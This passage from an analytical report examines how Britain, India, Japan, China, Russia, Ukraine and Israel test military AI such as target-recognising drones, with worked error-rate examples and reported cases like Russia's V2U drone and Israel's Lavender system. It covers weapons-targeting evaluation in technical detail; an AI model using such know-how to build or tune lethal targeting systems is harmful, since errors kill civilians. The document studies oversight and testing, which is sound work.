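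An appendix suggests 14 tools from the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit. One is a nine-question survey of how much people trust a system, and another detects distribution shift. A few fit the drone less well. FairML, for instance, checks how a model's predictions relate to attributes such as gender and race, but the drone's testers would need to compare errors across types of vehicle and terrain. The tools are examples, so a project can choose others.

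Japan's guidelines apply only through the end of development. They recommend letting military units try out prototypes, improving the drone in response, and handing risk management to the units once the remaining risk is acceptable. The technical review also checks whether the design lets operators improve the system when they notice a fault. The guidelines do not specify how often a unit must measure the recogniser's errors after the handover.

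*The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), a summary by Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists several projects, including one on AI for uncrewed aircraft that runs from fiscal 2022 to 2027. That project resembles the drone in this example but began before the guidelines appeared. The ministry decides case by case how to treat such projects, so this one may not have gone through every review.

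The detailed procedures are in separate rules, and the ministry does not appear to have published the outcome of any review. It calls the guidelines a living document, but version 1 seems to be the only one so far.

### One drone under three sets of rules

| | Britain | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk class | One of five, using criteria that are not public | Unknown, though the framework is risk-based | High-risk, if it passes the legal review |
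| Required evidence | Hazard analysis, separate verification data, and tests across and beyond the intended conditions | Evidence on five principles, but the tests are not public | Legal review of the concept, then technical reviews at several milestones |
| Approver | The Army, central committees, a top official or ministers, depending on the rating | Not named in the announcement | Review meetings within the defence ministry |
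| Duties after fielding | Monitor performance and surroundings, test updates, and withdraw an unsafe system | Unknown | Few in the guidelines, which end with development |

Japan's rules on risk are the clearest. They plainly require both reviews for the armed drone, and its developers cannot avoid them by predicting that operators will catch every mistake. Britain's rules are more flexible, which suits a policy that covers personnel software as well as weapons, but they give the drone's developers more influence over the level of scrutiny.

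The results change if the army removes the weapon and uses the drone only to report targets to an artillery unit. The British rules would still apply, and the team would still have to consider what happens when the recogniser is wrong. In Japan, the result depends on whether reviewers count the guns as part of the system. If they do, the AI affects a destructive function and the drone needs a legal review. If they don't, the project can assess itself, which leaves much the same gap as the Pentagon's directive does.

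The British and Japanese rules also differ on moving the armed drone from desert to forest. In Britain, the forest would be outside the approved conditions, so the Army would have to show that the drone performs acceptably there. If engineers retrained the recogniser, both its old and new abilities would need testing. Japan's AI guidelines would not cover the move if the drone had already left development, unless the ministry began a new project to adapt it. Other Japanese rules may still require tests.

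## What is known about testing in China and Russia

Testing in China and Russia is harder to assess than in India, which has published the principles of its framework for military AI but not the tests. Neither China nor Russia appears to have published test procedures, pass marks or results for its AI-enabled weapons, so outsiders have to work from indirect evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it shows fairly well | What it shows poorly |
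|---|---|---|
| Official statements | The position a government is willing to defend | What its testers do |
| Military standards and procurement notices | What the armed forces require or want to buy | Whether a product arrived and passed its tests |
| Articles by officers and engineers | Which problems specialists can discuss in print | How widespread or current the problems are |
| Outside analysis, including of captured weapons | What a weapon contains and how it behaves | How much testing it had before it reached the front |

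China and Russia may run tests that do not appear in this record. The faults in American testing are well known partly because GAO can question the testers and publish their answers. Neither China nor Russia seems to have an auditor that does this in public. Published principles are equally weak evidence of practice, because a government can promise human control at the United Nations while its engineers build a drone without it.

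### Human control in Chinese policy

China's official position on military AI dates back at least to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). In a later paper for talks on autonomous weapons, China (2022) called on states to develop military AI prudently and ensure that weapons comply with humanitarian law. The ministry's *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), a fuller statement submitted to the United Nations, advocates a "people-centered approach", also translated as "human-centred", in which people always bear final responsibility and weapons stay under human control.

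Chinese diplomats have since repeated this position. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry added that China would maintain policy transparency, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In June 2026 the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an irreversible trend and said its responsible use matters to everyone's security (Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026).

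The 2025 submission does not define human control. The operator in the earlier example had less than four seconds to check each vehicle the drones flagged, but might still count as being in control because no attack could happen without approval.

The submission proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different management for each level. This resembles the British and Japanese approach of sorting projects by risk, but the submission does not name the levels or specify which tests a system at each level would have to pass. It is also a proposal to other governments, so it does not show that China has such a system at home.

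China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also say that human commanders should make the final decision. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the PLA Daily, the official military newspaper. The number of articles that explicitly reserved the final decision for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number of articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share of AI articles that reserved the decision for a human grew only from about 5% to 6%.

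Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases in the PLA Daily. This shows how often an idea appears in the newspaper, but may misrepresent individual articles. The counts are good evidence of the official position because the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, controls the newspaper. That position is open to interpretation. DT Next reports that the PLA Daily favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", which might include a drone that chose its own targets within a commander's plan.

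### Who tests Chinese equipment

The Equipment Development Department of China's Central Military Commission oversees weapons testing, but little is public about how it or any other Chinese body tests AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) describes two other bodies that help develop the technology: the Science and Technology Commission, which promotes innovation, and the Academy of Military Science, which combines new technology with ideas about how to fight. It is unclear whether any Chinese office is as independent as the Pentagon's operational test office.

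In one publicly known experiment, scientists at a college of China's National Defence University built a "virtual commander" that leads forces in simulated wars, Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*. They confined it to the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

Chinese companies also sell testing tools. Defense One (2025) describes RealSafe, a RealAI product that automatically builds test cases meant to fool a model and checks how well the model withstands them. A red team could use such a tool on a target recogniser. The sale of RealSafe shows that China has the expertise, but not that military testers use the product.

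### What Chinese specialists criticise

Bresnick's study is based on Chinese-language articles that specialists wrote for one another. Bresnick searched an academic database for work from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon" or "deterrence", read the 130 relevant articles, and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 listed different affiliations or none.

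Many of the Chinese authors' complaints concern data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data are recorded on paper and seldom digitised. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and some authors worried that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a weapon trained on exercise data may behave differently in battle. Even combat data might not help much, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label reliably, and testers would have the same difficulty establishing the ground truth.

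Several authors recommended methods that let a model learn from few examples, such as transfer learning, which adapts a model trained on a similar problem. These methods reduce the data needed for training but not for testing. A recogniser trained on only 50 images would still need as many independent trials as any other.

The authors also criticized testing itself, noting that testers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, that trials are expensive and that some are dangerous. China lacked standards for testing intelligent weapons, and authors called for standard datasets for AI-enabled missiles and dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment. Some wanted every supplier to test its part thoroughly before anyone connected the parts. A drone would then need testing on its own and again in a swarm.

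Many of the authors did not trust the technology. They wrote that neural networks are hard to explain, that an enemy can deceive them with specially altered inputs, and that unreliable weapons could hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by accident. At least one urged caution in using military AI at all. These worries are much like the Pentagon's, so Chinese specialists are unlikely to be indifferent to testing.

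Bresnick treated recommendations as signs of existing weaknesses, because authors who openly criticise the PLA may damage their careers. This approach is sensible but can mislead. An engineer who calls for a new test site may have found a serious gap, or may just want funding. Censorship could hide other problems, and many authors probably had no access to secret programmes. The articles are at least four years old, so China may since have written the standards recommended in them.

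### Newer evidence on China

A more recent review, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), covers over 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. It found that PLA decision-makers increasingly recognize that integrating AI across the force will be difficult and may create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. This fits the earlier call to test connected systems as well as their parts.

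Concern about data has also grown in the military press. Lim found about 340 PLA Daily articles that linked AI to the quality or management of data, including nine in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. Some warned that skewed training data could lead a model to direct fire at secondary targets, or that narrow data could produce a model with "high score, low ability", which does well in evaluation and badly in use.

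Lim argues that the newspaper avoids discussing a political cause of bad data. Xi Jinping has removed most of the Central Military Commission he appointed in 2022, and officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report only success. Disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that some units invent them. But Lim found no article linking false reporting under political pressure to the data that military AI depends on.

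False reports could spoil a test as well as a model. Suppose a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 vehicles are ready when only 70 are. A planning tool that predicts 90 will match the brigade's records perfectly but be wrong by 20 vehicles. Lim points out that target recognisers are less exposed because they learn mostly from sensors. The argument is plausible, but it is inferred from what a newspaper leaves out, and Lim does not identify a Chinese system that false reports have damaged.

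Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests with keywords and a language model, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset themselves. Most of the requests had fairly small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that units were trying out prototypes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

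The notices show what the PLA wanted, but not whether suppliers delivered it or how it performed. A six-month contract is not evidence of careless testing, since soldiers may try a prototype for years before relying on it. The collection contains no classified notices and none for major weapons, which are likely to get the most formal tests. Other researchers will struggle to check the findings because the notices are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

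Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. If so, testing only the software would be especially risky, because inexperienced officers are less likely to notice a bad recommendation. Lim objects that the PLA Daily contains almost no support for replacing commanders' judgement with AI. Both could be right, since an army may buy tools for purposes its newspaper would not endorse.

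This evidence is not enough to rank Chinese testing against American testing. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure even how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

### Russia's rules on paper

Russia has described its approach to testing in more detail than China has, at least at the United Nations. In its 2025 submission, it called for comprehensive tests at all stages of a weapon's life, including in realistic conditions, and for criteria to decide when a weapon is ready. It also said that in 2022 its armed forces had adopted a concept for developing and using AI weapons, but gave no details.

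The submission lists testing in real operating conditions as one of eight ways to keep a weapon under human control, alongside measures such as limiting its targets and being able to switch it off. Russia holds that control need not be direct. A drone with no operator might therefore count as controlled if engineers had tested it and a commander had limited where it could fly.

Russia also counts reliability among the eight, but it objects to other states introducing "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into the discussion, arguing that these terms have no general relation to law. In a working paper the following year, the Russian Federation (2026) kept this position and pointed out that Article 36 does not oblige states to share the results of legal reviews. This position gives other governments little basis for asking how often a Russian weapon fails.

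Russia's defence ministry has issued military standards for automated command systems, on subjects such as terminology, architecture and communications. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which draws on Russian military journals, finds that the standards fail to address newer needs in cybersecurity and data governance. Developers often begin work without complete information about what users need, partly because the military still collects this information on paper questionnaires. Testers can verify that software meets its specification, but they have a poor basis for judging whether the specification suits the task.

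Official trials can be a misleading guide to how a system performs in the field. Russian forces reportedly used the Unified Tactical-Level Control System, a command system, in a large exercise in 2016, and it was in production by 2018. Reports from the field later described unreliable data links and limited resistance to jamming. Either the exercise did not reveal these faults or the defense ministry went ahead despite them. The ministry planned to hold field trials of a newer system, Svod, in autumn 2025 and then begin large-scale production.

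Russia's defence ministry still relies on Soviet-era state research institutes to develop its command systems. CSIS judges the institutes good at missiles and other familiar hardware but short of the people and methods that modern software and AI require. The state armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 includes the development of test ranges, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*. A draft law of March 2026 would introduce state certification of civilian AI but exempts defence and security.

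### Testing at the front

Much Russian testing takes place in combat. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov told President Putin that Russia had sent more than 1,000 types of new and upgraded equipment to the front for testing in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Russia tested more than 1,000 new types of military equipment in 2025* (2026). The figure covers all kinds of equipment, and it is unclear how many types used AI or how many failed.

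CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes how Russia develops and tests drones, using official documents, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Volunteers and civilian engineers build a design, troops try it in battle, and the state pays to mass-produce what works. The Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, started in garage workshops and had reached the front by May 2024. Since August 2025, the volunteer group Project Archangel and the arms maker Kalashnikov have jointly evaluated designs from independent developers.

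Combat exposes a drone to real jamming, weather and enemy fire, which a test range can only imitate. But combat is a poor way to measure errors. If 60 of 100 drones disappear, their makers may not know whether the enemy shot them down or the software chose the wrong object. In 2025 the military began to collect drone video, flight data and strike results systematically, which should help, though not with drones that have no radio link. Keeping whatever destroys the most targets may also mean ignoring harm to civilians.

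Outsiders have found it hard to establish even which Russian weapons use AI. A CNAS study of Russian military AI (2024) found that it was often difficult to tell whether the defence ministry had used such weapons at all. Manufacturers' claims are not enough to establish this. The maker of the Lancet attack drone has advertised better target recognition and guidance in the last moments of flight, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike told CSIS that a person had probably steered the drone to its target.

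The evidence is stronger for the V2U, another attack drone. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, but had a computer able to run object-recognition software. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and has continued to develop it despite civilian casualties.

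CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision, but an operator could have been involved, because drones intercepted in the following two months still had modems. Russia's 2025 submission calls for an operator or a higher-level control system to be able to intervene and deactivate a weapon. Later drones that receive no signals more clearly fall short of this, because nobody can deactivate them remotely.

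## Collecting test data in combat: Ukraine and Israel

Ukraine also tests weapons at the front. Its defence ministry collects and labels drone video, which companies use to train and score AI models. Analysts quoted in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* believe Ukraine has organised its combat data better than Russia has. In 2023, according to Israeli journalists, the Israeli army tested an AI system called Lavender in wartime by checking a sample of the people it had marked as militants, then relied on it to choose targets in Gaza.

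### From drone video to test data

ThePrint's *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters story from December 2024, describes one of the largest archives, held by OCHI, a non-profit system that brings together video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its makers built it in 2022 so that commanders could watch all nearby drones on one screen. They started storing the video only when they realised it could serve as a record of the war. By late 2024 they had 2 million hours of video and were adding five or six terabytes a day.

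People have to label what each frame of this video shows before anyone can use it to score a target recogniser. A developer who makes AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that good labels matter far more than a good model, and that cleaning and labelling data is among the most expensive parts of the work.

The defence ministry's main labelled collection is Avengers Labs. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, it contains 5 million frames, mostly from DELTA, the country's battle-management system. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, so they are much more varied than continuous video of the same length, which would last about 56 hours at 25 frames a second. Frames from one flight are not independent trials, so the number of flights is a better guide than the number of frames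 to how much testing the collection can support.

Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, has a separate data collection for drones that intercept other drones. *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a secure environment, built on software from the American company Palantir, where Ukrainian developers can train and test models on ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets. TechRadar's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* reports that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, also offers customers more than 500,000 hours of Ukrainian drone footage.

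| Collection | Reported size | Main users |
|---|---|---|
| OCHI | 2 million hours of video in late 2024 | Ukrainian commanders |
| Avengers Labs | 5 million labelled frames | Approved Ukrainian and foreign companies |
| Brave1 Dataroom | Not given | More than 100 Ukrainian companies by June 2026 |
| Enabled Intelligence's library | Over 500,000 hours of video | Government and commercial customers |

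### The "Test in Ukraine" scheme

Foreign manufacturers can also have their weapons tested in Ukraine. Brave1 launched "Test in Ukraine" in July 2025 for products including drones, electronic warfare systems and AI software, Euronews (2025) reports. In the simplest version, a company sends its product, trains Ukrainian users online and waits for their report, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). The company can also send engineers to adjust the product during the tests, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies* (2025). Some tests take place on ranges in conditions "close to combat" instead of at the front.

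The German company Diehl completed the first trial, which tested an uncrewed ground vehicle. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms* that Brave1 had received 45 foreign applications by August 2025.

Adjusting a drone between combat flights is closer to developmental testing than to the operational tests in American law, which exclude the manufacturer's staff from most roles. It improves the drone quickly, but makes its performance hard to measure. If engineers change the software after every ten flights, 50 flights provide only ten trials of each version. Ten flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. A foreign army considering buying the drone should therefore ask which version flew, and how many times.

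### Who gets the data, and on what terms

In March 2026 Ukraine's cabinet approved an "experimental project" to let partners train AI on combat data (Interfax-Ukraine, *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data*, 2026). Applicants are ineligible if they have owners or managers with ties to Russia, own businesses there, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. Those the ministry approves sign a licence.

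The data stay on the ministry's platform. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media in *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training and validation code but cannot copy the data. The ministry's terms do not allow allies the "direct access" to more than 2 million hours of footage described in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026).

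Ukraine has diplomatic as well as security reasons for not letting partners take the videos home. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, point out that partners would need Ukraine less if they could. Because they cannot, they have to keep coming back for newer data.

Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April 2026 and signed one with Britain on 24 August. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is not legally binding, but it provides for pilot projects, joint assurance and research on synthetic data. A month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for Avengers Labs, especially for systems that keep working without communications or satellite navigation. Ukraine anonymises the data and releases them after a delay to protect troops who are still fighting, according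 to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026).

If the ministry holds back some labelled frames, it can score every company's model on images no developer has seen, which makes it harder to tune a model to the test. But a company that can't browse the data will struggle to find wrong labels, or near-copies shared between the training and test sets. Because of the delay, a model may also pass a test that uses data from a battlefield that has since changed. British policy requires a project team to ask suppliers to justify confidence in their data, but the team would find it hard to judge these risks alone.

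### What the data leave out

Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025) observe in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* that battlefields seldom provide complete, consistent, high-quality data. Gaps are most misleading when data are more likely to be missing in cases where the system failed, because the model then looks better than it is.

Lost drones can bias combat data. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones, and 60 transmit video until the end. Their recognisers chose the right object in 54 of those 60 cases, or 90%. The other 40 drones lost contact on the way. If all 40 chose correctly, the true rate is 94%, and if none did, it is 54%. The true rate is probably between these, but the army should not assume it is 90%, because the jamming or bad weather that cut the link may also have confused the recogniser. Collecting more video of the same kind won't narrow the range. The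 army would have to recover some of the lost drones' onboard recordings, or fly a second drone to watch the first.

Missed targets are harder to count because there may be no record of them. The defence ministry reports that software trained on Avengers data detects "70% of all enemy targets" in real time, but does not explain how it established the total. Suppose drones film 100 hidden vehicles, people and software together notice 80, and the software alone finds 56. The software has found 70% of the known vehicles but only 56% of the total. To estimate the true total, testers could have analysts search a random sample of video frame by frame, or compare the video with what troops find when they later take the ground.

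Even a visible object can be hard to label. An analyst may be unable to tell a working tank from a burnt-out one or a good decoy. A second analyst's labels will expose some mistakes, but both may mistake the same decoy for a real tank.

Jamming can fill a video with static or freeze it. Annotators who can't identify anything in such a frame may discard it, which would leave mostly clear pictures in the test set. Kot and colleagues value records of jammed flights because developers can use them to make drones more resistant to jamming. Testers should also keep these frames and score them separately, using labels from a clearer view of the same scene where one exists.

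Finally, because of distribution shift, data from one front may not suit another. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli combat data, which come largely from overhead surveillance and campaigns against weaker opponents, cannot replace Ukraine's. By the same reasoning, Ukrainian data cannot fully prepare a drone for a war at sea or in a jungle. Even on one front, a single overall score hides large differences between tasks. Another National Guard developer told Euromaidan Press that spotting a Shahed attack drone at long range and following a small quadcopter 200 metres away are different problems that need separate evaluations.

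The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data far from the front. The system uses this data and buried fibre-optic cables to detect people, including protesters, approaching a British defence site. Its testers will also need recordings of ordinary British activity, such as people walking dogs and vans making deliveries, which a war zone is unlikely to provide.

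### Filling the gaps with synthetic data

Developers can make some of the missing images themselves. They might build a three-dimensional model of a new armoured vehicle, place it in a digital landscape, and produce thousands of pictures from different heights and in different weather. This is useful when an enemy has just introduced a vehicle and only a few photographs of it exist. The labels are also exact, because the software that draws the vehicle can record which pixels belong to it. Developers can also add static to real pictures to imitate jamming.

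But exact labels do not make the pictures realistic. If the designers give every vehicle the same anti-drone cage while real crews weld together whatever they can find, 10,000 pictures will test the recogniser against only one cage, even if the backgrounds vary. Likewise, making 100 variations of each of 60 photographs produces 6,000 images of only 60 real scenes.

The British defence ministry warns that a recogniser can also rely on traces of the method that produced the pictures. For example, if developers paste tanks into photographs of real fields, this can leave a faint edge around each tank, which the recogniser may learn to look for. Testers can check for this by pasting in haystacks and sheds. If the recogniser reports these as tanks, it has probably learned to look for the edge.

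Steckler and Winter-Levy say synthetic data is improving rapidly but is not yet a substitute for real combat data. Enabled Intelligence promotes its real footage as better than synthetic data, though it has an interest in that comparison. Practice A of the experts' white paper sensibly treats synthetic data as a supplement to real data. Synthetic images are most useful for finding weaknesses. If a recogniser fails on images with simulated fog, testers should investigate why, but even if it passes, they still need to test it in real fog.

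### Why most alerts can be false

The ministry's 70% figure is also incomplete because it comes without a false-alarm rate. As in the earlier tank example, the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all objects that are targets.

Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects. A drone flies over 20 targets and 980 other objects, such as tractors, sheds and wrecks. The recogniser finds 19 of the targets and raises 49 false alarms, so only 19 of the operator's 68 alerts, or 28%, are right.

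In general, if the recogniser finds a share r of the targets and wrongly flags a share f of the other objects, and the base rate is b, then

share of alerts that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

The same recogniser gives very different results in different places:

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Hits | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
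| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 50 | 4% |

A labelled combat archive may resemble the top row more than the bottom one. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that the ministry prioritises data with direct operational relevance, and the ministry's published list of what Avengers Labs covers includes only military objects. This focus makes sense for training, but a test set with few tractors and ambulances will make the alerts look more reliable than they are. Testers can correct for this by measuring the two error rates separately and then applying the base rate of the place where the drone will fly.

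If the recogniser in the example found all 20 targets, the share of correct alerts would rise only from 28% to 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to 79%. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.5%, testers would need to run the recogniser on 598 independent objects that are not targets and get no false alarms.

A second drone may also help. If it checked all 68 alerts and its errors were unrelated to the first drone's, it would confirm about 18 targets and only two or three of the false alarms. But the errors are likely to be related, because a tractor under a net may look like a tank to both.

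### The reported check of Lavender

Lavender dealt with people instead of vehicles. An investigation by two Israeli publications, +972 and Local Call, described it as an AI-based system that the Israeli army used to identify people for assassination (Fortune, 2024). *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) reports that the investigation's reporters spoke to six intelligence officers on condition of anonymity.

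The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, according to an extract from the investigation on iSideWith. The staff concluded that Lavender had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. An officer identified as B., quoted by Common Dreams, said that staff at first checked for errors by the machine but later checked only that the target was a man. Another source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target.

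The army denied using AI to create kill lists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024). According to The Conversation, it also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. An army can have such a rule while some of its officers ignore it, so both accounts may be partly true, but they conflict on what Lavender was for. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

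If the check took place as the officers described, its basic design was reasonable. Checking a random sample of the people a system has marked gives an estimate of the share it marked correctly, and that estimate reflects the real base rate. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and found that Lavender had marked 270 of them correctly. The true share would probably be between 86% and 93%, so a list of 10,000 people would probably include between 700 and 1,400 marked by mistake.

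This calculation covers only the chance error from checking a sample instead of the whole list. It also assumes that the staff correctly judged who was a militant. If they relied on the same intelligence as Lavender, they could repeat its mistakes, such as those caused by a record that wrongly linked a phone to a militant. In a stronger check, the staff would use evidence that Lavender had not used and judge each person before seeing its classification. They would also need to check some people whom Lavender had not marked, because a sample of marked people cannot show how many militants the system missed.

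Measuring affiliation with Hamas also does not establish whether an attack is lawful. Humanitarian law protects a civilian who works for a Hamas-run ministry, unless that person takes a direct part in the fighting. If 30 of the 270 people were protected civilians of this kind, Lavender would have identified their affiliation correctly, but only 240 of the 300, or 80%, could be lawful targets. The 90% figure does not cover whether a target was at home when the bomb fell or how many other people were there.

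The result would also apply only to the list at that time. If the army later added another 10,000 people about whom the system was less certain, and only 60% of them were militants, the share of correct names on the list would fall from 90% to 75%. The army would notice only if staff kept drawing new samples, and B.'s account suggests that the checks became less thorough.

It is not clear whether the army had set a minimum acceptable score before it saw the 90% result. Without one, officers under pressure to find targets could have accepted almost any score.

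### Is combat the most realistic test?

CEPA, a think tank, says Ukraine offers experience that no laboratory, simulation or peacetime exercise can replicate. A real enemy changes its camouflage and jamming as soon as a new drone starts to work, and testers on a range can only guess at those changes.

Combat provides realistic conditions, but a fair comparison also needs controls. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from around 10–20% to 70–80%. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell such drones. Some improvement is very plausible, because a drone that steers itself does not need the radio link that jamming cuts. But without controls, it is hard to know how much of the improvement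 came from the software.

Two equally good drones can have different success rates in combat if crews use them against different targets. For example, a new drone and an old one might each hit 80% of easy targets and 20% of hard ones. If crews send the new drone against easy targets nine times out of ten, and the old one against hard targets nine times out of ten, the new drone will succeed in 74% of its missions and the old one in 26%. An army could avoid this bias by choosing at random which drone flies each suitable mission. Ukraine probably flies enough missions to do this without disrupting its operations much, at least for cheap drones that do similar jobs.

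Harm to civilians is a more serious objection. A false alarm that would waste a munition on a test range can, in combat, kill someone who never agreed to take part in a test. UNITED24 Media notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight. Myronenko told the outlet that operators make the final decision. But the ministry also lists a scenario in which an uncrewed system enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". If that logic includes an attack, there may be no operator to catch a false alarm.

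Armies can test new software with much of the realism of combat and less of the danger by running it silently, as in the earlier example of drones that search a forest before anyone uses their labels in an attack. This would expose the software to real weather, jamming and camouflage before its mistakes could hurt anyone, but would not show how operators respond to its alerts.

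## Testing people and machines together

A silent trial leaves out the operator, who can correct the software's mistakes or add new ones. An army that tests the software and the operator separately still doesn't know how many mistakes they will make together. Practice H in the experts' white paper covers whether people can supervise a system under operational conditions. Testers also need to find out whether that supervision improves the results.

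### How a pair can do worse than the software

Suppose a drone's target recogniser proposes 1,000 attacks, and 10% of the proposals are wrong. The operator accepts 90% of the wrong proposals and overrules 5% of the right ones.

| | Operator approves | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is right (900) | 855 | 45 |
| Proposal is wrong (100) | 90 | 10 |

The pair gets 90 + 45 = 135 cases wrong, or 13.5%, while the software alone would get 10% wrong. The operator corrects ten mistakes but makes 45 new ones. In general, if the software is wrong in a share e of cases, and the operator accepts a share a of the wrong answers and overrules a share o of the right ones, then

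pair's error rate = e × a + (1 − e) × o.

The calculation assumes that every proposal is either right or wrong, that rejecting a wrong one corrects the error, and that the operator's habits stay the same. It also counts both kinds of mistake equally, which an army may not want to do. The operator in this example prevents 10 of 100 wrongful attacks but causes 45 missed targets. Some commanders would accept that, so testers should report each figure as well as the total.

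A trial of the software alone measures only its error rate, e. A test of the pair has to measure how often the operator approves wrong proposals, a, and how often the operator overrules right ones, o. The overall approval rate can't replace these measurements, because operators with the same rate can make different numbers of mistakes. This operator approves 945 of the 1,000 proposals. Another operator who approved every right proposal and 45 of the wrong ones would also approve 945, but that pair would make only 45 mistakes. An operator who still overruled 5% of right proposals would have to catch more than 45% of the wrong ones for the pair to make fewer mistakes than the software alone.

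Improving the software does not remove the problem. If the recogniser were wrong in only 2% of cases and the operator's habits did not change, the two together would be wrong in 6.7% of cases, more than three times as often as the software alone.

Testers also need to test people without the software. If operators alone got 20% of cases wrong, the pair's 13.5% error rate would improve on the old method, even though the software alone made fewer errors.

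It is hard to measure how often operators accept wrong answers, because good software seldom gives any. In 300 proposals, this recogniser would make about 30 mistakes. If operators accepted 27 of them, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 73% to 98%. Testers can plant extra mistakes, but operators who see many mistakes may become more careful than they would be in the field. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. It is therefore better to keep mistakes rare and test more operators for longer, though this costs more.

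### Time, workload, awareness and trust

Besides accuracy, testers should record the time an operator takes over each decision, because an average may not reveal that some were rushed. An operator who spends 40 seconds on one proposal and two seconds on each of the next nine averages nearly six seconds.

Workload is harder to observe. Testers can ask operators to rate their mental effort, time pressure and frustration on a standard questionnaire, such as NASA's Task Load Index. They can also add a second task, such as answering radio calls, and measure how much performance on the main task drops. Operators may be equally accurate with two drone displays when there are few alerts, but if one display takes all their attention, their accuracy with it will probably fall first when the number of alerts doubles.

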